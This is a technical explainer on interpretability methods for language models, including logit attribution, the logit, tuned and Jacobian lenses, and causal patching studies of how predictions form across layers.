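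An exact split can still mislead. In the rotated toy model, where layer 3 undoes layer 2's rotation, layer 2 contributes −2.2 to "Paris" instead of 1.2, and layer 3 contributes 5.4 instead of 2.0. Both splits add up to 3.6, but layer 2 now seems to hurt "Paris" rather than help it, because direct attribution decodes layer 2's output as if layer 3 did not change it.

McGrath and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference. A component's direct effect is the change in output when the component changes and everything else keeps its original value. Its total effect also includes the responses of all later components. When the divisor is held fixed, direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of setting a component's output to zero.

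### Erasure

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of later heads erasing an earlier head's output in a four-layer model. One first-layer head writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers subtracted the first-layer head's output from what these six heads copy, most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads were responding to that output.

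Attribution treats the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues used this to construct misleading prompts, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly predicts "bottom", and attribution gives the first-layer head substantial credit for the model ranking it above "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text in 300 trials, its credit barely changed. The head writes much the same vector whatever the prompt, and this vector happens to point towards "bottom". Four other heads with high scores lost much of their credit under the same test.

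Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because constant contributions of this kind then tend to average out. They studied one head in one small model, but partial erasure is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's update tended to oppose the previous one, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if two updates have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

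When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's update up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion, which showed that the later layer responds to the earlier one. Among the strongest directions in an update, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others. They suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

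GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. Much of the early work on attribution used GPT-2, so attributing predictions to single layers may be less reliable on newer models. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured whole updates instead of logits, so it isn't known how much of the contribution attributed to one layer disappears in the next.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can be an unreliable way to check its attribution score. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

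McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would have done. One would expect it to do at least as much, since later layers also lose an input they may need.

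Two responses explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Erasure and self-repair can look the same in an ablation test, because in both cases a component has a high attribution score but removing it changes little. The score is misleading if a later layer always erases the component's output. But if another component compensates only after the removal, the score may be correct for the intact model, and the ablation understates what the removed component normally does. Telling the two cases apart requires recomputing the other components' contributions after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues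 did.

### Attempts at repair

Even without erasure or backups, direct attribution favours late layers, because their outputs tend to align better with the unembedding matrix. In the model examined in *Through the Looking Glass*, components in the later half received about twice as much credit as those in the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

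A learned linear map could reduce some of these errors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* notes that such a map can in principle account for changes in the normalization scale and for later attention heads that amplify or cancel a contribution, but not for later feed-forward blocks.

*DePass* (2025) proposes carrying the separate parts through the network instead of decoding them where they were written. To measure the influence of each input token, for example, it assigns each embedding to its own token and then updates every part layer by layer. The final parts still add up to the model's logit, but each now includes indirect effects. Such a method needs a rule for dividing a non-linear block's output among its inputs, and more than one rule is reasonable. If a neuron becomes active only when two inputs are present together, the arithmetic doesn't determine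 how much credit each should get.

Another option is to train a model whose predictions are easier to attribute to components. Oskin reports that in an ordinary transformer the credit for one token is spread over about a thousand small contributions. Adding a training penalty on units that are active together concentrated the credit on a short list of components. For example, the model's prediction of "than" came mainly from a unit that detects comparisons and a head that reads the comparative adjective.

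## What have these readouts shown about how predictions form?

Researchers have tested some of the best-known lens findings with causal interventions, but not others.

### False examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, but they often copy mistakes in those examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to find where in the network this copying happens. They gave 11 models classification tasks from 14 datasets, with up to 40 labelled examples per prompt. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had permuted labels, so that every positive film review, for instance, was labelled "negative". With 40 examples, the false labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points.

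In early layers, the lens was about equally accurate for prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones, and on all but one dataset the lens was more accurate at layer 16 than the final output. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. Belrose and colleagues later observed it in other models with the tuned lens.

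The lens reading is a kind of intervention here, because it is the answer the model would give if the later layers added nothing. Halawi and colleagues also switched off only the attention heads or only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. The table shows average accuracy with false labels, and the standard error is about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
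|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for almost the whole effect. In GPT-NeoX, the differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. They picked the top five using a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. On the 14 real datasets, setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss of accuracy on the correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. Direct logit attribution on the toy dataset also showed that the five selected heads raised the false label's logit by an average of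 6.5 more than the correct label's.

There is good causal evidence that late heads in GPT-J copy false labels, but it is less clear what the early layers are doing. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model computes the right answer and then gives the wrong one. A simpler explanation is that the early layers have not yet linked the examples to their labels, and so rely on the ordinary meaning of a word like "positive". This fits one of their controls, in which early layers did no better than chance after the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Stopping at the layer where the accuracies diverge also improved results on most datasets when the examples were correct, so late layers can make predictions worse even when there is no false information to copy.

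### Does Llama 2 work in English?

About 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 was in English, and 0.13% was in Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model uses English internally when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. One task was to translate a word such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the lens's probabilities for "花" and "flower".

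In the 80-layer version, the lens's distribution was nearly uniform for the first 40 layers, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. English words such as "flower" dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese words took over only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions showed the same order. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which would tend to erase any intermediate predictions in English.

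Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. Until layer 70, the hidden states pointed mostly in directions that hardly affect the logits, so the logit lens missed much of their content.

A small example shows why the lens can't separate these possibilities. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents an instruction to answer in Chinese. Let the unembedding vectors be (2, 0) for "flower" and (1, 3) for "花". A state of (2, 0) contains only the concept, but it gives logits of 4 and 2, so "flower" gets 88%. When a later layer adds the instruction, the state becomes (2, 1), the logits become 4 and 5, and "花" leads with 73%. "Flower" leads at first because its unembedding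 vector is better aligned with the concept, even though nothing in this example represents English.

### Concepts, languages and frequent words

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of shared concepts by patching. They ran the 32-layer Llama 2 on a prompt asking for the Italian word for "book", saved the state at the last position, and inserted it into a run asking for the Chinese word for "lemon". Inserting it at layer 11 or earlier did not change the answer. When they inserted it between layer 12 and about layer 16, the model answered "limone", the Italian for lemon. At later layers, it answered "libro", the Italian for book. The output language and the concept can therefore change separately, and in this task the model determines the language first.

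Dumas and colleagues also averaged a concept's states over prompts in several languages and had the model translate the average. If each state were specific to its language, averaging should have made the translation worse, but it improved. They found similar results in six other models. This is strong evidence that the models use shared concepts across languages, though these concepts could still be closer to English than to other languages.

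*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) presents a stronger case for English. Four larger models wrote sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and the researchers checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens before the word itself. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, as "water" and "lake" did in a French sentence about a boat. In Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B, function words such as prepositions and articles seldom did. This counts against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the lens just favours frequent tokens, because "the" is far more frequent than "lake". It doesn't count against the kind of alignment in the flower example.

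Schut and colleagues also pushed models towards a topic by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language, even for non-English text. They infer that the models choose topic words in an English-centred space. The English vectors may also have worked better because the models represent English sentences more accurately, which would make those vectors less noisy.

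The choice of readout strongly affects the results. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model of where each language's states lie. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two did. But those two have predictable biases as well, because the tuned lens learns to match the final output and the statistical model learns from states sorted by input language. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and say they can't determine which method is right. They also found that English was a weaker competitor in models with better multilingual abilities, so the results depend on the model as well as the readout.

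Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran a more direct causal test in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They took sentences that the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the last prompt position from the successful run into the failing one. In six comparisons where only the successful run was translating into English, copying at layer 15 raised the output's overlap with the English reference by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. A state from a run on an unrelated sentence had the same effect, so the patch supplied the language but no content. From layer 17, the matching sentence's state worked better than the unrelated one. The model settled on a specific non-English language only around layer 24.

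Qian and Scherrer conclude that English is a default that appears before the content, and they report the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model. The switch at layer 16 is weak evidence for a default, because the successful prompts had asked for English. The late choice of other languages is stronger evidence, but it seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues' finding that Italian was in place before the concept. The difference may come from the tasks, since Dumas and colleagues translated single words into very different languages, while Qian and Scherrer translated sentences and included close relatives such as Norwegian and Swedish.

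The default may have as much to do with the Latin alphabet as with English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert Malayalam words into other scripts. When Llama 2 13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40. These spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters, rather than the English word "tiger". Romanized fragments also appeared in other models and with four other target scripts.

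In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues took a Hindi prompt in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five late attention heads with those from the Devanagari version of the prompt. When they did this at every generated token, the answer always switched to Devanagari. They found no comparably small set of heads that produces Latin script, which supports their view that Latin is the default. This experiment only tests which script the model answers in, so the lens evidence is still the only support for the claim that conversion between two other scripts passes through Latin letters.

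### Facts recalled on the way to an answer

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", a model must first identify the singer, who is named in neither the question nor the answer, and then identify the singer's mother. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies of such questions. Yang and colleagues found that models identify the linking person internally, but found weaker evidence for the second step. Biran and colleagues located the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. When they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. Some failures therefore seem to occur because the first step finishes too late for the remaining layers to complete the second.

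Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) more room to compute by adding meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72% on sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

When the model was asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the logit lens decoded tungsten's number most easily at the early dots and carbon's at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, which suggests that it had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

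To test this causally, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values that later positions read from the dots with those from another question. Across 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, the typical rank of the other question's answer rose from 96 to 11. In a similar test on two-fact sums, they replaced only the 12 positions where the lens most often decoded the first number. This produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler, while replacing the other 41 positions had little effect, so the lens had evidently picked out positions that matter. In the single-fact test, however, the model gave the other question's answer only 13% of the time, so it probably has other ways to get the fact.

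These heatmaps were made for known answers, but Brauer and colleagues also decoded the hidden values without specifying them in advance. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples, summed the remainders across layers and dots, and ranked the tokens. The right values came first or second (for two-number sums, they filled the top two places) in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model interpreted the top 50 tokens, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%, partly because of contextual clues such as the names of elements. All the tasks had intermediate values that one or two tokens can name, and a plan or an intention might be much harder to decode.

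### Decodable but not always used

Some models learn to reason in internal vectors instead of written steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer of this kind that produces six such vectors before it answers. Its task was to compute

$$s_2 = s_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50, and $s_3$ is the answer. The lens decoded $s_2$ at all six vectors, with average probabilities from 36% to 71%.

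Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong $x_2$ and restored one vector at a time to its state from the correct run. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% of the accuracy and restoring the second about 70%, but restoring any later one recovered none. Restoring a later vector might fail only because the earlier copies of $s_2$ are still wrong. In another test, they let the answer position read just one vector, and any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The last two vectors failed both tests, although $s_2$ could be decoded from them too.

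With four or more steps, the lens and trained probes recovered only the last one or two intermediate values. Liang and Pan argue that the arithmetic lets the model skip part of the chain. Modulo 50, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so later values often don't depend on the exact earlier ones. With a prime modulus, where multiplying by a nonzero number never gives the same result for two different values, accuracy dropped and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to decode.

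*Beyond the Training Horizon* reports a similar mixture for models that run the same layers repeatedly. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained these models to follow chains of relations between entities. In one design, the lens decoded the correct intermediate entity at a fixed position after every pass, even for chains longer than any in training. When the researchers inserted the state from another example at that position, the model applied the next relation to the inserted entity, which showed that it was using this intermediate state. But on tasks that allowed shortcuts, the models could reach correct answers without representing every intermediate state.

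### Is a correct count suppressed?

Language models often miscount letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, linear probes at the end of the word predicted the count with over 80% accuracy on words not used to train them. Datta and colleagues argue that the models compute the right count and then suppress it in their final layers.

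The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is present. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some information had already been lost or become harder to decode. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's chosen answer minus that of the correct answer in the later layers. This gap widened in the last layers, most of all in Qwen2.5-3B.

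The gap can widen without suppression. If the correct count rises from 5% to 20% while the wrong one rises from 10% to 60%, the gap grows from 5 to 40 points, even though the correct count has become four times as likely. Datta and colleagues also included only wrong answers in this analysis, so the gap had to be positive by the end. Their patching results give limited support for suppression. One attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct answer, with an effect of 10% to 15%, but they consider patching less precise than the logit lens for isolating suppression. Halawi and colleagues' case for harmful late layers is stronger because removing the suspected heads improved the answers.

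### Stages of computation

The readings from Llama 2 suggest three stages: the first half of the layers is unreadable, the next layers represent concepts, and the final layers convert those concepts into words. Gupta and colleagues propose a different division, in which early layers produce guesses and later layers refine them. When they applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B, about 80% of the first layer's top guesses that were very common words had changed by the last layer, as had almost all of those that were rare words. No one has independently confirmed this result, and the tuned lens's tendency to fall back on common words could also explain it.

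Their study of multiple-choice questions is more convincing. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking in the first half of the model, and their order kept changing in the second half. To test this, Gupta and colleagues inserted a state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at later ones. The intervention didn't use the lens, yet the change came at about the depth where the lens first ranked all the valid options on top. This confirms when the model commits to a set of answers, but not that the later layers reason about which one is right.

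Gupta and colleagues also argue that models use fewer layers for easier tokens. When an answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first reached the top ranks at a much later layer than the rest, which fits this claim because "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text. Function words and punctuation also reached the top ranks at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. The lens may account for part of this difference, since a readout that defaults to common words will rank "the" highly before the model has done any computation to predict it.

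Csordás and colleagues measured the updates in Llama 3.1 70B without depending on a decoder in this way, and their results also suggest a change near the middle of the network.

### How much of this is refinement?

Nostalgebraist concluded from GPT-2 that a model makes a rough guess almost at once and then improves it layer by layer. This description is reasonably accurate on average for later layers. Updates in Pythia tend to point in the direction that lowers the loss, and late updates in Llama 3.1 70B mostly strengthen what is already there. The description fits early layers less well. Llama 2 gives nearly uniform readings for forty layers, which could mean that the model has no guess yet or that it has one the lens can't decode.

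Predictions don't always improve steadily, even in later layers. When GPT-J is given false examples, its accuracy rises and then falls. Unlike "million", which is a rough version of "billion", "flower" competes with "花", and the model can't answer correctly until "flower" stops being the most likely token.

The filler experiments are the hardest to reconcile with the 2020 account. In a row of dots, the next token is usually another dot, but the highest-ranked number under the lens may be 74, the atomic number of tungsten. The model stores this number for use at a later position, so a token that the lens decodes need not be a guess about what comes next.

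## Can a readout be built from what an activation causes?

The tuned lens can give an answer before the model has computed it, which makes it a poor tool for finding intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for changes of basis without being trained to match the output. It translates an activation using the average effect that small changes to the activation have on the model's final states.

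### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the state $h_l$ at one position and runs the rest of the model. If $\delta$ is small enough, the final state changes by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final state per unit change in coordinate $j$ of $h_l$.

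Attention lets a change at position $t$ influence the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$, so each such pair of positions in each prompt has its own Jacobian. A Jacobian from one prompt partly reflects what that prompt does with the information. In "the capital of France is", strengthening the direction for France makes "Paris" more likely, but in most contexts it would not. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the training data:

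$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The lens then applies this matrix before the model's own output step:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The top tokens are words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

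Computing $J_l$ needs no labels, but it takes one backward pass per coordinate of the final state. For a model as wide as the largest GPT-2, that would be 1,600 passes per prompt, though the passes can run in batches and each covers all layers. Reading an activation afterwards takes only one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues usually take the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because including the final layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

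*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, gives an example of why later positions matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the text shows which facts it will need. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there, so the logit lens is unlikely to rank it highly, but the information will affect later predictions. The review notes that J-lenses restricted to the same position only mildly outperform the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. However, those tests count a concept as found if it appears at any layer, so they would miss any advantage in finding it at an earlier layer.

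### What happens to a constant

The rotated toy model shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. Layer 3 receives the state (−0.9, 0.8), turns it back by 90 degrees and adds the same vector on every prompt:

$$h_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} h_2 + \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian is just the matrix. Every prompt gives the same one, and averaging changes nothing.

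| Lens | Vector it decodes at layer 2 | Paris, London, the |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−0.9, 0.8) | .03, .15, .82 |
| Jacobian lens | (0.8, 0.9) | .30, .33, .37 |
| Tuned lens | (1.8, 0.2) | .80, .16, .03 |

The J-lens undoes the rotation but leaves out what layer 3 adds regardless of the prompt. It predicts the output less accurately than the tuned lens does, but it better shows what the state contains before layer 3 runs.

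A lens that leaves out constants could still skip ahead. Suppose, as before, that layer 3 responds to a direction for the Eiffel Tower by adding a direction for "Paris". If this response were linear and the same in every context, the Jacobian would include it, and the J-lens would show "Paris" too early, as the tuned lens does.

A lens fitted by regression and the J-lens can differ greatly when a neuron has a threshold. Let $x$ be the strength of the tower direction, and let a neuron in layer 3 write $\max(0, x - 1)$ units of "Paris". On one prompt in a hundred, $x$ is 5 and the neuron writes 4 units. On the rest, $x$ is 0 and the neuron writes nothing. The regression line has a slope of 0.8, so the regression lens predicts all 4 units when $x$ is 5. The neuron's derivative is 1 on the rare prompts and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.01, so the J-lens predicts only 0.05 units for the same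 rare prompts. The tower direction still reaches the output through the residual connection, where the lens can decode it.

The review similarly argues that regression picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing.

This difference would disappear if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein. For a smooth function $f$ of a Gaussian vector $h$,

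$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope that a least-squares regression would find. Yan and colleagues therefore interpret the J-lens as approximating the best linear prediction of the model's future final states. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. The tower example is also far from Gaussian, which is why its two slopes differ by a factor of 80. If the Gaussian approximation were accurate, the J-lens would behave much like Yom Din and colleagues' linear shortcut and lose most of its advantage in finding intermediate steps.

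### Three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then recall its colour, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

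They chose this prompt and five others to illustrate how the older lenses fail, so their larger tests are better evidence. These used six sets of prompts that covered multi-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and typos. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They measured how often a lens ranked the concept among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

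The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the researchers read the activations at a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token gives little information about the concept.

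The J-lens did worst at predicting the model's next token. Its KL divergence from the model's output was higher than the logit lens's through most of the network, while the tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because the lens is not meant to anticipate the output. But a lens that returned random words would also score badly, so their argument depends on the J-lens doing well on the other tests.

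The comparison also showed that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers comes from its learned constant, while its trained matrix contributes almost nothing. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's directions for individual tokens were nearly the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With the constant removed, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers. More precisely, its *improvement* over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input. This supports the suspicion that common words in early tuned-lens readings reflect the model's average output more than anything in the layer.

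### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in layer $l$ associated with one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors and use them to change activations as well as read them. To exchange a source token's vector $v_s$ for a target token's $v_t$, they put the two side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swap the two coordinates:

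$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with random alternatives from the same category, the swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

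On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so the swap directly inserts part of the new answer. If that were true, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

In these interventions, J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often than the other lenses' vectors did in all three models. In a separate ablation test on multi-step facts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept.

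### J-space and the rest of the activation

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums of a small number $k$ of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, where no weight is negative.

Despite its name, J-space is a union of cones, not a subspace. In the rotated toy model, the J-lens vectors at layer 2 are (0, 2) for "Paris", (−1, 1) for "London" and (−2, 0) for "the". With $k = 1$, the cones are the three rays from the origin through these vectors. A subspace would also contain the vectors' sums and negatives, but the sum of the "Paris" and "London" vectors, (−1, 3), is on none of the rays, and neither is the negative of any of the three vectors. For larger $k$, the cones have more dimensions.

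The term has already caused confusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for the range of layers where the J-lens works best, but Gurnee and colleagues call that range the workspace layers. In Sonnet 4.5, it runs from about layer 38 to layer 92.

J-space accounts for only a small part of the activations. At a typical position in these layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above the level expected by chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

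To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Without using the J-lens, they derived a vector for each concept from the model's average activation after "Tell me about [concept]". They then split each vector into its part in J-space, which held a median of 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. All the changes were the same size, and a swap counted as successful if it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs.

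| What they swapped | Success when naming an item |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The result follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. They are directions that tend to make the model output a particular word, so they should be good at changing which word it outputs.

The same test on 90 two-step questions is stronger evidence because the model uses the intermediate concept without naming it. Swapping the J-space part of that concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. That second rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through J-space in later layers.

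A concept can also appear in J-space without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped the passage's language for another in J-space. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" in both cases. A J-lens reading reflects an activation's average effect over many contexts, so confirming the activation's effect in a particular context still takes an intervention.

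Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position had similarly uneven effects. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification and a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

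Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a limited store whose contents many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to the human workspace. The review considers the evidence for some kind of working memory strong but does not judge the analogy. The comparison is weakest on mechanism, because the theory relies on recurrent loops in the brain and a transformer has none within a single pass.

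### What survives the averaging

An average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. Suppose later layers rotate a two-dimensional state 90 degrees clockwise in half of all contexts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the other half. Each Jacobian preserves the length of a vector, but their average is zero, so the lens would show nothing.

Ostrow and colleagues looked for this problem in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using text that included news, poems, recipes and code. They compared the Jacobians' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions. In all four models, the average Jacobian's singular values had a different profile from those of the individual Jacobians.

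Their theory describes which directions survive. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for an effect $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau$. For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength with which the averaged matrix passes it on is a product of three factors:

$$\|Jv\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}_{\text{magnitude}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\text{lag coherence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}}_{\text{context coherence}}$$

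Magnitude is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position, and lower if it changes from token to token. Context coherence is 1 if the effect is the same in every context. Suppose an effect has size 2 at every later position but is reversed in a quarter of contexts. Its magnitude is 2, its lag coherence is 1 and its context coherence is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so its strength after averaging is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.

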